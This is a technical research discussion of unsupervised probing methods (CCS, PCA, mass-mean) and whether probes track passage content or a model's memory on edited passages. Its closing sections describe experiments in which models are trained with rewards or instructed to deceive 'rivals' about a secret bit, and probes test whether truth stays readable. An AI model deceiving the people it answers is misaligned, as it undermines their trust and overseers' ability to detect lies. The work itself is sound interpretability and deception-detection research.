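Farquhar and colleagues tested what trained probes find by adding distractions to three datasets: film reviews, topic classification, and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage. They used Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They fitted 50 probes per method from different random starts and reported all of them, whereas Burns and colleagues had reported only the run with the lowest loss.

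In the simplest test, half the prompts, chosen at random, ended with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". On film reviews with Chinchilla, accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance level (50%). PCA now sorted the reviews by the added word. The CCS probes split into two clusters, and a substantial number of them sorted by the word with 100% accuracy. The clusters differed only in the probes' random starting points, much as in the toy model.

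This result is puzzling because both copies of a pair end in the same word. A probe that detected only "Banana" would give both copies the same probability, and its consistency loss would be high. The explanation in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* is that a model may have a separate feature for the combination of the word and the verdict. This feature would be high for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and low for the other two combinations. It would therefore take opposite values in the two copies, and the added word would determine which copy gets the high value. Subtracting the "positive" and "negative" averages does not remove such a feature because each average covers both words.

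An edited passage would work the same way. Both copies contain the same passage and candidate, so neither of those alone can distinguish the copies. The copies differ in whether the verdict fits the passage and candidate.

In the second test, the prompt gave Alice's randomly chosen opinion of each film review and described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The unsupervised methods mostly found her opinion rather than the review's sentiment, and this time the CCS probes on Chinchilla did not split into clusters. The pattern was similar across the models and datasets, and for Chinchilla it appeared at every layer tested. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce it in Chinchilla and T5-11B. In T5-FLAN-XXL it took about five mentions, and even then some of the CCS probes did not track her opinion.

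In a third test, Alice gave no opinion on the item being classified. The prompt showed her classifying texts by topic and explained that she always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla predicted Alice's wrong answer, while PCA stayed accurate. CCS probes for T5-FLAN-XXL also stayed accurate. Farquhar and colleagues fixed the sign of each probe on the other topics, where Alice answers correctly, and kept that sign for the company texts. This scoring method is worth copying, and is the same procedure as fixing the sign on consistent data. The result is less secure, because *Cluster-norm* tried a version of the experiment on three other models and found high accuracy throughout.

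### How close an opinion comes to an edited passage

In both cases, the prompt contains text that favours one answer while the model has other information that favours another.

But the Alice experiment sets two parts of the prompt against each other, since the sentiment of a film review is in the review, a few lines above Alice's opinion. Germany is not in the edited passage, so that answer has to come from the model's memory. In the BoolQ version of the Alice experiment, the passage is the source of the correct answer, and it competes with Alice's opinion rather than with memory. CCS's answers mostly matched Alice's opinion. CCS was not very accurate on BoolQ even without her opinion in the prompt, so this is weak evidence that passages are less salient than opinions, and it doesn't show how passages compare with memory.

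Alice also uses the same word as the verdict. If she thinks the review is "positive", only the "positive" copy repeats her word. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected this match rather than anything about her beliefs. The edited passage contains "Taiwan" but no "Yes" or "No", so a probe could not succeed on it by matching the verdict to an earlier word. It could still succeed by combining the verdict with whether the candidate's name appears in the passage, which the third candidate taken from the passage would detect.

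Finally, the prompt comes close to instructing the model to agree with Alice, while most passages come with no such endorsement. The effect of repeating her opinion suggests also controlling for repetition, since a passage that mentions Taiwan six times may produce a stronger passage feature than one that mentions it once.

### Maths problems and political claims

Canavan and colleagues ran a test in 2026 that avoids the word-matching problem. They gave Llama 3.1 8B school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and a claim that the first solution was more correct. In the altered version, the writer of the prompt was unsure but reported a professor's numerical answer, which agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. The verdict was "True" or "False", so the probe could not match it to the professor's words. The probe had to pick up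 on which solution agreed with the professor, which is closer to checking a candidate against a passage.

Most of the methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. They included prompting and partly labelled probes as well as CCS and PCA, so the weakness is not confined to one loss function. Changing the punctuation of one solution changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and changing its tense did so by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. This is plausible, but their only evidence for the salience is the drop in accuracy it is supposed to explain. An independent measure would be better, such as the share of variance along a direction fitted using labels for the professor's answer.

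Their other test left the text unchanged. One dataset was LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labeled for accuracy and political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method agreed more with the leaning labels. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, all of them still did, except ensembles that pooled many PCA directions. Similarly, in a dataset of online comments, most methods tracked whether a comment was toxic at least as well as whether it was sexually explicit, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

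Of these tests, LIAR probably comes closest to testing the model's memory, because a political statement usually doesn't contain the information needed to judge its accuracy. However, an 8-billion-parameter model may not have learned whether many of the statements are accurate, and CCS can hardly find knowledge the model lacks. In a test on edited passages, the filter for remembered facts would remove this uncertainty.

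LIAR also suggests that rewording the question may not be enough to direct CCS to a particular source. If one feature is much more salient than the other, prompts that say "according to the passage" and prompts that say "in reality" could lead to the same direction. Wording does matter in some cases. Farquhar and colleagues got better accuracy from Chinchilla on a set of common misconceptions by adding an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid popular myths.

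Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS did best on the unaltered maths problems. They took the sign with the higher AUROC, which is harmless here because the two features are uncorrelated, but would not be on edited passages with two candidates. Choosing the sign with labels is still common. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, selects the best CCS run by its loss and then uses training labels to orient the score. On edited passages, someone would first have to decide whether "false" means contradicting the passage or contradicting the facts.

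Mixing datasets can also distract CCS from truth. Canavan and colleagues combined maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, hoping the methods would be less confident about the opinions. Instead, CCS separated the maths from the politics. It could similarly separate original passages from edited ones if the edits leave traces, such as a clumsy sentence about a country that could not have been there. It would therefore make sense to score every direction against a third label for whether the passage was edited.

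In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report poor results on a task that involved spotting malicious sequences of computer commands. They partly attribute these results to a more mundane distraction, the length of the answers.

### Normalizing within clusters

If a salient distraction causes CCS to fail, one remedy is to remove it before fitting the probe, as *Cluster-norm* does. It first averages the two activations in each pair, which cancels whatever differs between "Yes" and "No" and keeps what they share, such as the word "Banana". It then groups the pairs by these averages with a standard clustering algorithm. Finally, it centres and rescales the "Yes" and "No" activations separately within each group, whereas CCS does so once for the whole dataset. In a group containing only "Banana" prompts, the feature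 that combines the word with the answer is constant across the "Yes" activations and across the "No" activations, so subtracting each set's average removes it.

The table gives the accuracy on film reviews with Mistral-7B, scored against the true sentiment.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalization | Within clusters | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
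| Random words | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Clustering improves CCS by a large margin, but in the row for Alice's opinion it may have fixed something other than deference to Alice. Under ordinary normalization, only a few of the CCS probes on Mistral-7B followed her opinion. Most were close to chance on the sentiment without tracking her view. In the other models, her opinion often distracted the probes, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had found.

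Canavan and colleagues later tried the method on the maths problems with the professor's answer, and it did not appreciably improve either CCS or PCA, possibly because each problem came with a different number and no word like "Banana" was repeated for the clusters to form around. Edited passages would vary in the same way, with a different pair of entities in almost every question.

Even where clustering works on edited passages, it might determine whether the probe finds the passage feature or the memory feature, without the experimenter intending it. The method assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the knowledge the probe is supposed to find, an assumption *Cluster-norm* lists among its limitations. But both copies of a pair contain the passage and the candidate, so their average could easily reflect whether the passage names the candidate. If clusters formed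 by that difference, each would contain only supported or only unsupported candidates, and centring within them would remove the passage feature and leave the memory feature. If they formed around familiar and unfamiliar answers, centring would remove the memory feature instead.

*Cluster-norm* states that the method cannot separate a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates for a character. On a set of claims that included common misconceptions, presenting the answers as those of a careful professor raised PCA's accuracy from 0.66 to 0.79, and both figures were the same with and without clustering. An edited passage raises a similar difficulty, because a model reading about a war with Taiwan may represent what is true according to the passage much as it represents what is true according to the professor.

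### Many directions score well

Farquhar and colleagues discuss a reply to the theorems from Burns, who suggests that perhaps a model has only a handful of features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and work out which one is the model's knowledge. They doubt that the list would be short, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs is roughly consistent. For the same reason, they expect that adding more logical requirements to the loss would not help much. Entity substitution, for example, replaces every mention of Germany, so the edited passage is mostly coherent, and the claims it supports would satisfy rules about "and" and "or" as well as the rule about negation.

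The reply is stronger for edited passages, because there are two specific candidates and the tests with mixed data and a third candidate can distinguish between them. But a high score on such a test may not mean much on its own. Farquhar and colleagues cite Roger (2023), who built several different probes for the same data that all had low CCS loss and high accuracy. If many directions separate the examples, finding one of them is weak evidence that CCS identified anything in particular.

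Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, measured how serious this problem can be in a similar conflict between text and memory. Yen wrote false years into biographies of well-known people and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct break them into single claims, allowing it to correct errors. The model restored the true year from memory in 108 claims and copied the false one from the text in 62. Yen then tried to separate the two groups with a probe trained on a different question-answering dataset, made by entity substitution. The probe was trained on labels marking whether the passage conflicted with the original answer, so it was not a truth direction. Its AUROC at the last layer was 0.98.

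Some random directions separated memory answers from passage answers quite well on the same claims. At that layer, 95% of random directions had an AUROC between 0.09 and 0.91, and values near either end indicate good separation. The 95% range was at least 0.6 wide at every layer. After correcting for the number of layers tested, Yen found that the trained probe beat random directions only at the last layer. It no longer beat them there when Yen drew the random directions to match the spread of the claims' own activations.

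Part of the reason may be that the two groups of claims differ in obvious ways that a few high-variance directions might capture, though Yen did not test this. Subtracting one copy in a contrast pair from the other removes some such differences, but not all, as "Banana" and "Shed" show.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports that CCS, even with the best layer and the better sign, reaches only 67% accuracy on maths solutions, 63% on common misconceptions and 53% on judging which of two responses is better. A CCS score of 0.9 against the passage answer would be much higher, but it would be weak evidence that CCS selects for that answer if random directions also reached 0.9 on the same passages under the same rules for choosing the sign and the layer.

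## What principal-component and mass-mean methods select

The direction CCS finds depends partly on its random starting point. Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no starting point because it calculates its direction in one step from the spread of the activations. This makes it easier to predict whether PCA would follow the passage or the model's memory on edited passages.

Burns and colleagues centre the activations as they do for CCS, then take the difference h⁺ − h⁻ for each pair. PCA finds the direction along which these differences vary most, the top principal component. They then split the pairs into two groups according to which side of zero each pair falls on along this direction. The two copies in a pair are almost identical except that one is true and the other false, so they expect the main difference between the copies to be related to truth.

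Over the same five models and ten datasets, PCA averaged 70.1% accuracy and CCS averaged 71.2%. A variant that looks for a direction along which the differences form two clusters averaged 70.2%. The gap between PCA and CCS was much wider on a sixth model, T0, where PCA reached 65.3% and CCS 77.6%. Burns and colleagues left T0 out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets.

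### How the mixture enters the calculation

In the toy model, each "No" activation is the negative of the "Yes" activation. Their difference is therefore 2h, and we can work with h. Its first coordinate is *s_c* · *a* (the passage feature) and its second is *s_m* · *b* (the memory feature). PCA needs the covariance matrix, which lists how much each coordinate varies and how much the two vary together.

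If both labels are balanced, the coordinates have averages of zero and variances of *a*² and *b*². Their covariance is *ab* times the average of *s_c* · *s_m*. That product is +1 for a consistent pair and −1 for a conflict pair. If a share *q* of the pairs are conflict pairs, the average is (1 − q) − q, which we can call r:

r = 1 − 2q

Σ = [[a², r·a·b], [r·a·b, b²]]

The top principal component is the eigenvector of this matrix with the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without rotating, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor, which here equals the variance along that direction.

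When the data contain only consistent pairs, r = 1. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, the matrix is [[9, 6], [6, 4]]. Multiplying it by (3, 2) gives (39, 26), which is 13 times (3, 2), so PCA returns the direction (3, 2), a blend of the two features. All the variance lies along this direction, so the data cannot be used to separate the passage from memory.

With **conflict pairs only**, r = −1 and the top component is (3, −2), again with an eigenvalue of 13. The reverse, (−3, 2), is an equally good answer. One of these directions marks Taiwan as true and the other Germany.

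**When one pair in four is a conflict pair**, r = 0.5 and the matrix is [[9, 3], [3, 4]]. The eigenvalues are about 10.4 and 2.6, and the top component is about (1, 0.47). Taiwan on the edited passage is at (3, −2), so it scores 3 − 2 × 0.47, or about +2.06. Germany scores about −2.06.

The table adds an equal mixture and repeats the calculation with the two strengths swapped. A positive score means the direction marks Taiwan, the passage answer, as true. The sign comes from the original passages wherever there are any. The larger coordinate of each direction is set to 1, so the scores are on a different scale from the earlier ones.

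| Share of conflict pairs | Direction, passage stronger (3 and 2) | Taiwan's score | Direction, memory stronger (2 and 3) | Taiwan's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.67) | +1.67 | (0.67, 1) | −1.67 |
| 0.25 | (1, 0.47) | +2.06 | (0.47, 1) | −2.06 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0) | +3 | (0, 1) | −3 |
| 1 | (1, −0.67) or its reverse | +4.33 or −4.33 | (−0.67, 1) or its reverse | −4.33 or +4.33 |

As long as the labels are balanced and some original passages are available to fix the sign, the direction follows the stronger feature in conflicts at every mixture, but the mixture affects the margin. A direction fitted to consistent data contains so much of the memory feature that Taiwan's score is only a little over half what it is when the direction is fitted to the equal mixture. This smaller margin leads to more errors when activations are noisy. On the equal mixture, PCA returns only the stronger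 feature, even if it is just slightly stronger.

### When the mixture changes the winner

Unbalanced labels can reverse the result. Suppose an experimenter mostly proposes answers the passage supports, so that 45% of the pairs propose Germany after the original passage and 45% propose Taiwan after the edited one. The other two combinations, which the passage doesn't support, make up 5% each. Half the proposed answers still match the model's memory, but 90% now match the passage.

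When a share *p* of the labels are +1 and the rest are −1, their variance is 4p(1 − p), which is 0.36 for a share of 90%. The variance of the passage coordinate therefore drops from 9 to 3.24, even though the passage feature is as strong as before, while the variance of the memory coordinate stays at 4. The two labels remain uncorrelated, so PCA switches to the memory feature and marks Germany as true on edited passages.

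*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* describes the same mechanism for a single truth feature. In its tests, CCS became considerably less accurate on film reviews once the ratio of "Yes" to "No" questions reached 20 to 80. On RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, this happened only at about 10 to 90. Moderate imbalance may therefore do little harm when truth is the only strong feature, but it could change which feature PCA finds when two are similarly strong.

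Rescaling the activations can also change the direction PCA finds. Farquhar and colleagues divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting. In the toy model, this would give both features a strength of 1. With one conflict pair in four, PCA would then return (1, 1), which gives Taiwan and Germany the same score on edited passages. A real feature is spread over thousands of coordinates, so rescaling would not make the two strengths exactly equal, but it could change which is stronger if they were close.

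### Salience in real models

The order of two features can also differ between models and between layers. Marks and Tegmark ran PCA on activations for single statements rather than on differences between copies. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and "x is smaller than y" statements separated along the opposite direction. In LLaMA-2-70B, both sets separated along a common direction.

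Their explanation has the same structure as the toy model. One feature might correlate positively with truth in both datasets, while another correlates positively in one and negatively in the other. PCA picks out whichever feature varies more. For statements about cities, they suggest the second feature could be close association, such as that between Beijing and China. Association correlates positively with truth in plain statements and negatively once "not" is added. If we count the passage's answer as true, the memory feature likewise correlates positively with truth on original passages and negatively on edited ones.

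In LLaMA-2-13B, the directions separating true from false statements about cities were opposite for plain and negated statements in early layers, then at right angles, and the same in later layers. If a similar shift occurred on edited passages, PCA would follow memory at one layer and the passage at another, so a result from a single layer would not show which one PCA follows, even for that model.

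Farquhar and colleagues' test with "Banana" and "Shed" shows that salience can depend on the task. On film reviews, PCA separated examples by the added word instead of the correct answer. On topic classification with the same model, Chinchilla-70B, the correct choice varied along the first component and the added word along the second, so PCA stayed accurate. On the same topic questions with T5-11B, PCA was near chance even without the added words, although a probe trained with labels could do the task. The information was in the activations but did not vary enough for PCA to find it. Likewise, if PCA failed to follow the memory answer on edited passages, the activations could still contain the remembered fact.

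### CCS as an eigenvalue problem

PCA seems to ignore the requirement that a claim and its denial get opposite verdicts, but its formula includes a version of it. Let A be the scores of the "Yes" copies along some direction and B the scores of the "No" copies. Then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance is negative when the two scores tend to have opposite signs, and a negative covariance increases the total. The research group EleutherAI describes this term as encouraging negation consistency. The first two terms reward large scores, much as the confidence loss in CCS does.

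PCA can favor a direction with larger scores over one that separates the two copies more consistently. Suppose that along one direction the two copies always score +1 and −1 or the reverse, so the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Along another direction each copy scores +3 or −3 independently of the other, so the variance is 9 + 9 = 18. PCA picks the second direction, even though the two copies get the same score there half the time.

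Schouten and Bloem argue that the scores of the two copies should cancel, and that we should judge how well they cancel relative to the size of the scores, because otherwise a direction along which nothing varies would look perfectly consistent. They turn this into an eigenvalue problem in two ways. The first subtracts the separate variances of the two copies from the variance of the difference, which leaves −2Cov(A, B). The two directions in the example then score 2 and 0, with the consistent one scoring higher. The second divides instead, which gives 4/2 = 2 and 18/18 = 1. Both have exact solutions, so unlike CCS they don't depend on random starting points. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* had earlier proposed a loss based on the midpoint of each pair and the displacement between its copies, and found that one setting produced weights very similar to those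 of CCS.

On Llama-2-7B, both versions matched CCS almost exactly on the datasets where CCS was reliable. Where the accuracy of CCS varied between random starts, both versions generally scored within its range.

The choice between the two versions could matter a great deal on edited passages. In the toy model, the subtraction version gives the same directions as PCA, so it follows the stronger feature. The division version gives every direction a ratio of 2, so it does not favor either feature. Suppose the passage coordinate also contains variation that both copies share, with a variance of 1, and that the labels are uncorrelated. The ratio for the passage feature drops to 36/20 = 1.8, while the ratio for memory stays at 2. The division version would then return the memory direction, while PCA and the subtraction version would still return the passage direction. Schouten and Bloem found that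 their two versions performed similarly, but they did not test data with two competing answers.

The eigenvalues can also help show how many features are present. If a dataset isolates one feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, as Schouten and Bloem found on Amazon reviews. On COPA, where pleasantness competed with the right answer, they found two large eigenvalues. An equal mixture of original and edited passages should also produce two, which would be 9 and 4 in the toy model's covariance matrix. But consistent data alone and conflict data alone each produce only one, 13, because the two features always move together in consistent data and always move in opposition in conflict data. A single large eigenvalue on either kind of data would wrongly suggest that only one feature was present.

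Their extension to several features is close to a design for edited passages. They wrote four versions of each statement about a city, with the right or wrong country and with or without a negation. The first direction separated true statements from false ones, the second tracked whether the statement would be true without its negation, and the third tracked the negation itself. Pairing the original and edited passages with two candidate answers also gives four versions. Whether the passage supports the candidate would correspond to truth, whether the candidate is the memory answer would correspond to truth without the negation, and whether the passage was edited would correspond to the negation. One calculation could rank all three features, although a negation inside a statement may affect the activations differently from a passage placed before it.

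### The same feature at two tokens

Schouten and Bloem also compared activations at the answer token, which differs between the two copies, with those at the full stop after it, which is the same in both. The table gives accuracy for some of their datasets at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. The fourth column gives the most accurate of the first five components at the full stop.

| Dataset | PCA, answer token | PCA, full stop | Most accurate component, full stop | CCS (median), full stop |
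|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 99% | 51% | 97% (second) | 98% |
| Amazon reviews | 94% | 53% | 92% (second) | 93% |
| Comparisons | 100% | 56% | 94% (fourth) | 92% |
| Spanish words | 98% | 99% | 99% (first) | 99% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 87% | 87% (first) | 88% |

For cities, truth is in the first component at the answer token and in the second at the full stop, one token later. Schouten and Bloem think PCA probably fails at the full stop because it finds a direction with high overall variance, as in the example with unrelated scores. Their subtraction version reached 99% at the full stop.

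Finding the component that tracks truth required labels. On edited passages, one component might track the passage and the next might track memory, so it would be better to score the first several against both answers than to report only the top one. Studies also need to report which token they used. Marks and Tegmark ran PCA on single statements and found that activations at the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, for example grouping statements that ended in "China", so the full stop is not always the worse choice.

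### How often CCS and PCA agree

Farquhar and colleagues counted how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer. If two methods with accuracies x and y made their errors independently, they would agree on a share xy + (1 − x)(1 − y) of the questions. For two methods that are both 80% accurate, that is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, or 68%. Averaged over ten CCS runs, CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent errors would predict for every model and dataset compared. Farquhar and colleagues take this as support for the view that CCS's results depend mostly on the contrast pairs and little on its consistency requirement.

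However, sharing more errors than independent probes would is only weak evidence that the methods are interchangeable. Any two probes fitted to the same activations would probably share some errors, because some questions are hard for the model. The small gap in average accuracy is better evidence that the methods are usually interchangeable. They still give different results in some of the cases most relevant here, such as the statements about cities probed at the full stop and the texts about companies that Alice always misclassified. A result from one method on edited passages may therefore not hold for the other.

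### Mass-mean directions and their labels

Marks and Tegmark introduced mass-mean probing after noticing a weakness in logistic regression, the usual way of fitting a probe with labels. When an unrelated feature is not at right angles to truth, logistic regression tilts its own direction to avoid interference from that feature. This can help with sorting the examples, but the result no longer points along the truth direction. Subtracting two averages avoids the tilt:

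θ = μ_true − μ_false

Here μ_true and μ_false are the average activations of the statements labelled true and false. The probe gives an activation x the probability σ(θ · x). For new examples from the same distribution as the training data, Marks and Tegmark use a corrected version, σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x), where Σ is the covariance of the activations after subtracting each group's own average. The correction gives less weight to directions in which examples with the same label vary a lot, and makes the method equivalent to linear discriminant analysis.

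They also tested whether the directions affect a model's answers. They shifted LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false statements along each direction and measured how much this moved the model towards labelling the statements as true, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means it treated them like true ones. With directions fitted to plain and negated statements about cities, mass-mean scored 0.85, logistic regression 0.33 and CCS 0.31. But a mass-mean direction fitted only to likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, even though probes fitted to that text were poor at classifying statements overall. So a large effect on a model's answers does not show that a direction represents truth.

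On conflict data, the mass-mean direction depends on which answer the experimenter labels as true. In the toy model, labelling Taiwan as true on edited passages gives θ = (3, −2) − (−3, 2) = (6, −4), while labelling Germany as true gives (−6, 4). These opposite directions come from the same activations, and each has an AUROC of 1 against the labels used to fit it.

When the data mixes conflict and non-conflict pairs, a direction fitted to memory labels can still follow the passage. Suppose one pair in four is a conflict pair. The average true activation is then (1.5, 2), because the passage also supports the memory answer in most pairs, and θ is (3, 4). Taiwan on the edited passage scores 3 × 3 − 2 × 4 = +1, so the direction marks the passage answer as true. In the toy model this happens whenever fewer than about 28% of the pairs are conflict pairs. The corrected version fixes this by giving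 little weight to the passage feature, which varies widely among examples with the same memory label. With random noise of variance 1 added to each coordinate, Taiwan's score becomes about −6.8.

On a balanced mixture, where half the pairs are conflict pairs, an experimenter could also use mass-mean to predict which answer PCA will follow. This takes two fits, one with passage labels and one with memory labels. The length of each resulting vector is twice the strength of the corresponding feature, and PCA should follow the stronger feature. Here, passage labels give θ = (6, 0) and memory labels give (0, 4), so the passage feature is stronger.

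Clustering methods are easy to confuse with mass-mean because they also compare the averages of two groups. Farquhar and colleagues used k-means, which divides the pair differences into two groups so that each point is close to its group's average. It needs labels only to decide which group is true. In their experiments it performed much like PCA.

In the toy model, the line between the two k-means averages on conflict data alone would be the same as the mass-mean line, but k-means would not determine its sign. On an equal mixture, the tightest grouping divides the points by passage support, since that feature is stronger. However, a run that starts with the points divided by memory would stay there, because each point is already closer to its own group's average than to the other. The usual remedy is to run k-means from several starting points and keep the tightest grouping, which again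 favours the stronger feature.

If the mass-mean labels come from data where the passage and memory agree, labeling doesn't require a choice between them. In the toy model, these labels give the direction (6, 4), which lies on the same line as the PCA direction but has a known sign.

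## Carrying a direction from consistent data to conflict data

An experimenter can fit a direction on consistent data and apply it unchanged to edited passages. The result may depend on the data used for the fit. Original passages agree with the model's memory. Researchers often fit truth directions on bare statements, such as "The United States fought Germany in the First World War", which come with no passage, so only the model's memory can support them.

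### What the toy model predicts

On the original passages, PCA and mass-mean both give a direction along (3, 2). On the edited passage, Taiwan is at (3, −2). Its score is 3 × 3 − 2 × 2 = +5, so the direction marks the passage answer as true.

This assumes that the two features stay as strong when they disagree as when they agree. Suppose that on edited passages the strength of the passage feature falls to 1 and that of the memory feature rises to 3. Taiwan is then at (1, −3) and scores 3 × 1 − 2 × 3 = 3 − 6 = −3, so the same direction now marks Germany as true. In general, if the strengths are *a* and *b* on the fitting data and *a′* and *b′* on the edited passages, Taiwan's score is

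aa′ − bb′.

We cannot determine *a′* or *b′* from consistent data. The balance might well shift, since just rewording a question can switch a model's output from one answer to the other.

With CCS, the results on edited passages can also depend on the starting direction. Every fitting point lies on the line through (3, 2), so any part of the starting direction perpendicular to that line has no effect on the loss, and gradient descent doesn't change it. This perpendicular part runs along (2, −3) or its reverse. On the edited passage, (2, −3) gives Taiwan a score of 12, while (3, 2) gives 5. Two runs could therefore give identical scores on original passages and opposite verdicts on edited ones. Longer training helps because the part along the line keeps growing while the perpendicular part stays the same size.

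Bare statements have no passage feature. Germany is at (0, 2), Taiwan is at (0, −2), and the fitted direction is (0, 1). Taiwan scores −2 on the edited passage no matter how strong the passage feature is, so the direction follows memory.

That prediction depends on the model having two separate features. The model might instead have a single truth feature that reflects memory when there is no passage but changes when a passage contradicts memory. Taiwan would then be represented as false in a bare statement and as true after the edited passage, so a direction fitted on bare statements would follow the passage.

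| Fitting data | Two separate features | One feature that the passage rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statements | Memory answer | Passage answer |
| Original passages | Depends on the strengths | Passage answer |

The top row is the useful test, but its two outcomes are not equally informative. A direction that marks Germany as true could also mean that there is only one feature and the passage did not change it. To rule that out, the experimenter would have to show that the model had represented what the passage says, for example by finding another direction in the same activations that picks out Taiwan.

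The two features could also be 60 degrees apart instead of at right angles. The direction fitted on bare statements would then pick up half the strength of the passage feature. Taiwan would score 3 × 0.5 − 2 = −0.5, and a little noise could make the score positive.

### How far a passage turns the direction

For each statement, *How Context Shapes Truth* takes the difference between the activations for a true and a false completion, with and without a context, and measures the angle between the two differences. In four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, the angle was close to 90 degrees in early layers, fell sharply towards the middle layers, and then stayed level or rose, depending on the model and dataset. Contexts that contradicted the model's memory consistently produced larger angles than contexts that agreed with it.

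Separate features at right angles would not produce this if their strengths stayed fixed. In the toy model, the difference between Germany and Taiwan runs along (0, 2) without a passage, (3, 2) with the original passage and (−3, 2) with the edited one. Both passage directions are about 56 degrees from the no-passage direction. If the features were 60 degrees apart, the angles would be 37 degrees for the original passage and 79 for the edited one. If the passage completely overwrote a single feature, the angles would be 0 degrees for the original passage and 180 for the edited one.

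The result therefore suggests that the features partly overlap, but not that they are a single shared feature. The lengths of the differences also suggest overlap. Overlapping features reinforce each other when they agree and partly cancel when they conflict, and in the final layer of three of the four models, true and false were farther apart in the agreeing contexts.

There are other explanations. The contradicting contexts were longer, averaging 82 words against 51, and a stronger passage feature would also widen the angle. The prompts also told the model to support or refute each statement, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, so each difference includes the change of instruction, which was the same with and without a context.

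*Probing the Geometry of Truth* tests transfer more directly by fitting several probes, including mass-mean, on bare statements and applying them to Llama-3.1-8B as it answers questions about passages. The probes still mostly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But the passages had not been edited to contradict the model's memory, so a direction that tracked either source could have succeeded.

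The same paper includes a slightly more informative test on summaries of news articles. A model may not remember the details of a particular article, in which case only the text can show that a summary is false. The above-chance results hint that a direction fitted on bare statements can detect whether a passage supports a statement when the model doesn't remember the answer. This evidence is weak because the true and false summaries came from different collections and may have differed in style.

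In another test, the prompt contained five worked examples on unrelated questions. Making the last three wrong had almost no effect on the probes, so false text about one question evidently doesn't always change their output for another.

### When two labels agree on every fitting example

Jayabahu gives a general reason why success on consistent data is such weak evidence of what a probe measures. A probe is fitted to activations and labels, so if two labels agree on every fitting example, fitting with either one gives the same probe. The fitting data then cannot show which of the two the probe measures. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Passage support and memory are perfectly aliased on original passages, and more data of the same kind would not separate them.

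Jayabahu showed the consequences with the game in which a model should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival. The prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1, and the user asks for its value. Each trial uses a new pair of letters to encode the two possible answers, so a probe can't succeed by learning which letter comes next.

The answer the game calls for is the true bit with an ally and the opposite bit with a rival. A probe fitted on ally trials that tracks this answer will therefore score below chance as a truth probe on rival trials. The table gives the AUROC against the true bit on rival trials, using final-layer activations.

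| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on allies | Probe fitted on allies and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards, larger steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards, original settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
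| Mistral-7B, trained with rewards | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The first row averages three training runs. Taken alone, the 0.006 could mean that the model had stopped representing the truth or had learned to hide it. The last column rules out the first explanation, because a different probe reads the true bit perfectly from the same activations.

The last two models each gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, so about half of those answers were wrong. These models' probes did not reverse. A probe fitted on aliased data, where two labels agree, may therefore follow either label.

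Here, edited passages replace the rival trials. Even if a direction fitted on original passages scored 0.006 against the memory answer, the remembered fact could still be fully present in the activations. An experimenter could check by fitting two probes on both original and edited passages, one with memory labels and one with passage labels. If both probes scored high, both answers would be readable from the activations, but this would not show which one CCS or PCA finds.

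### Keeping a probe or fitting it again

Jayabahu also compared keeping one probe frozen across prompts with refitting it for each prompt. Llama-3.1-8B played a simpler version of the game under 15 instructions for dealing with rivals, with the same weights throughout. The probe fitted under one reference instruction supplied the frozen direction for the other 14.

The frozen probe had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials, while probes refitted for each instruction ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 on the same trials. The refitted scores alone would suggest that some wordings inverted the model's representation of truth. Under one instruction, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on rival trials the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. This result, from real activations, matches the toy model, where the leftover part of a CCS direction makes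 two probes that are perfect on consistent data classify conflict data in opposite ways.

The model's behaviour did not explain the spread in probe scores either. Two of the instructions produced false answers to rivals at almost the same rate, 80.3% and 80.5%, yet their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

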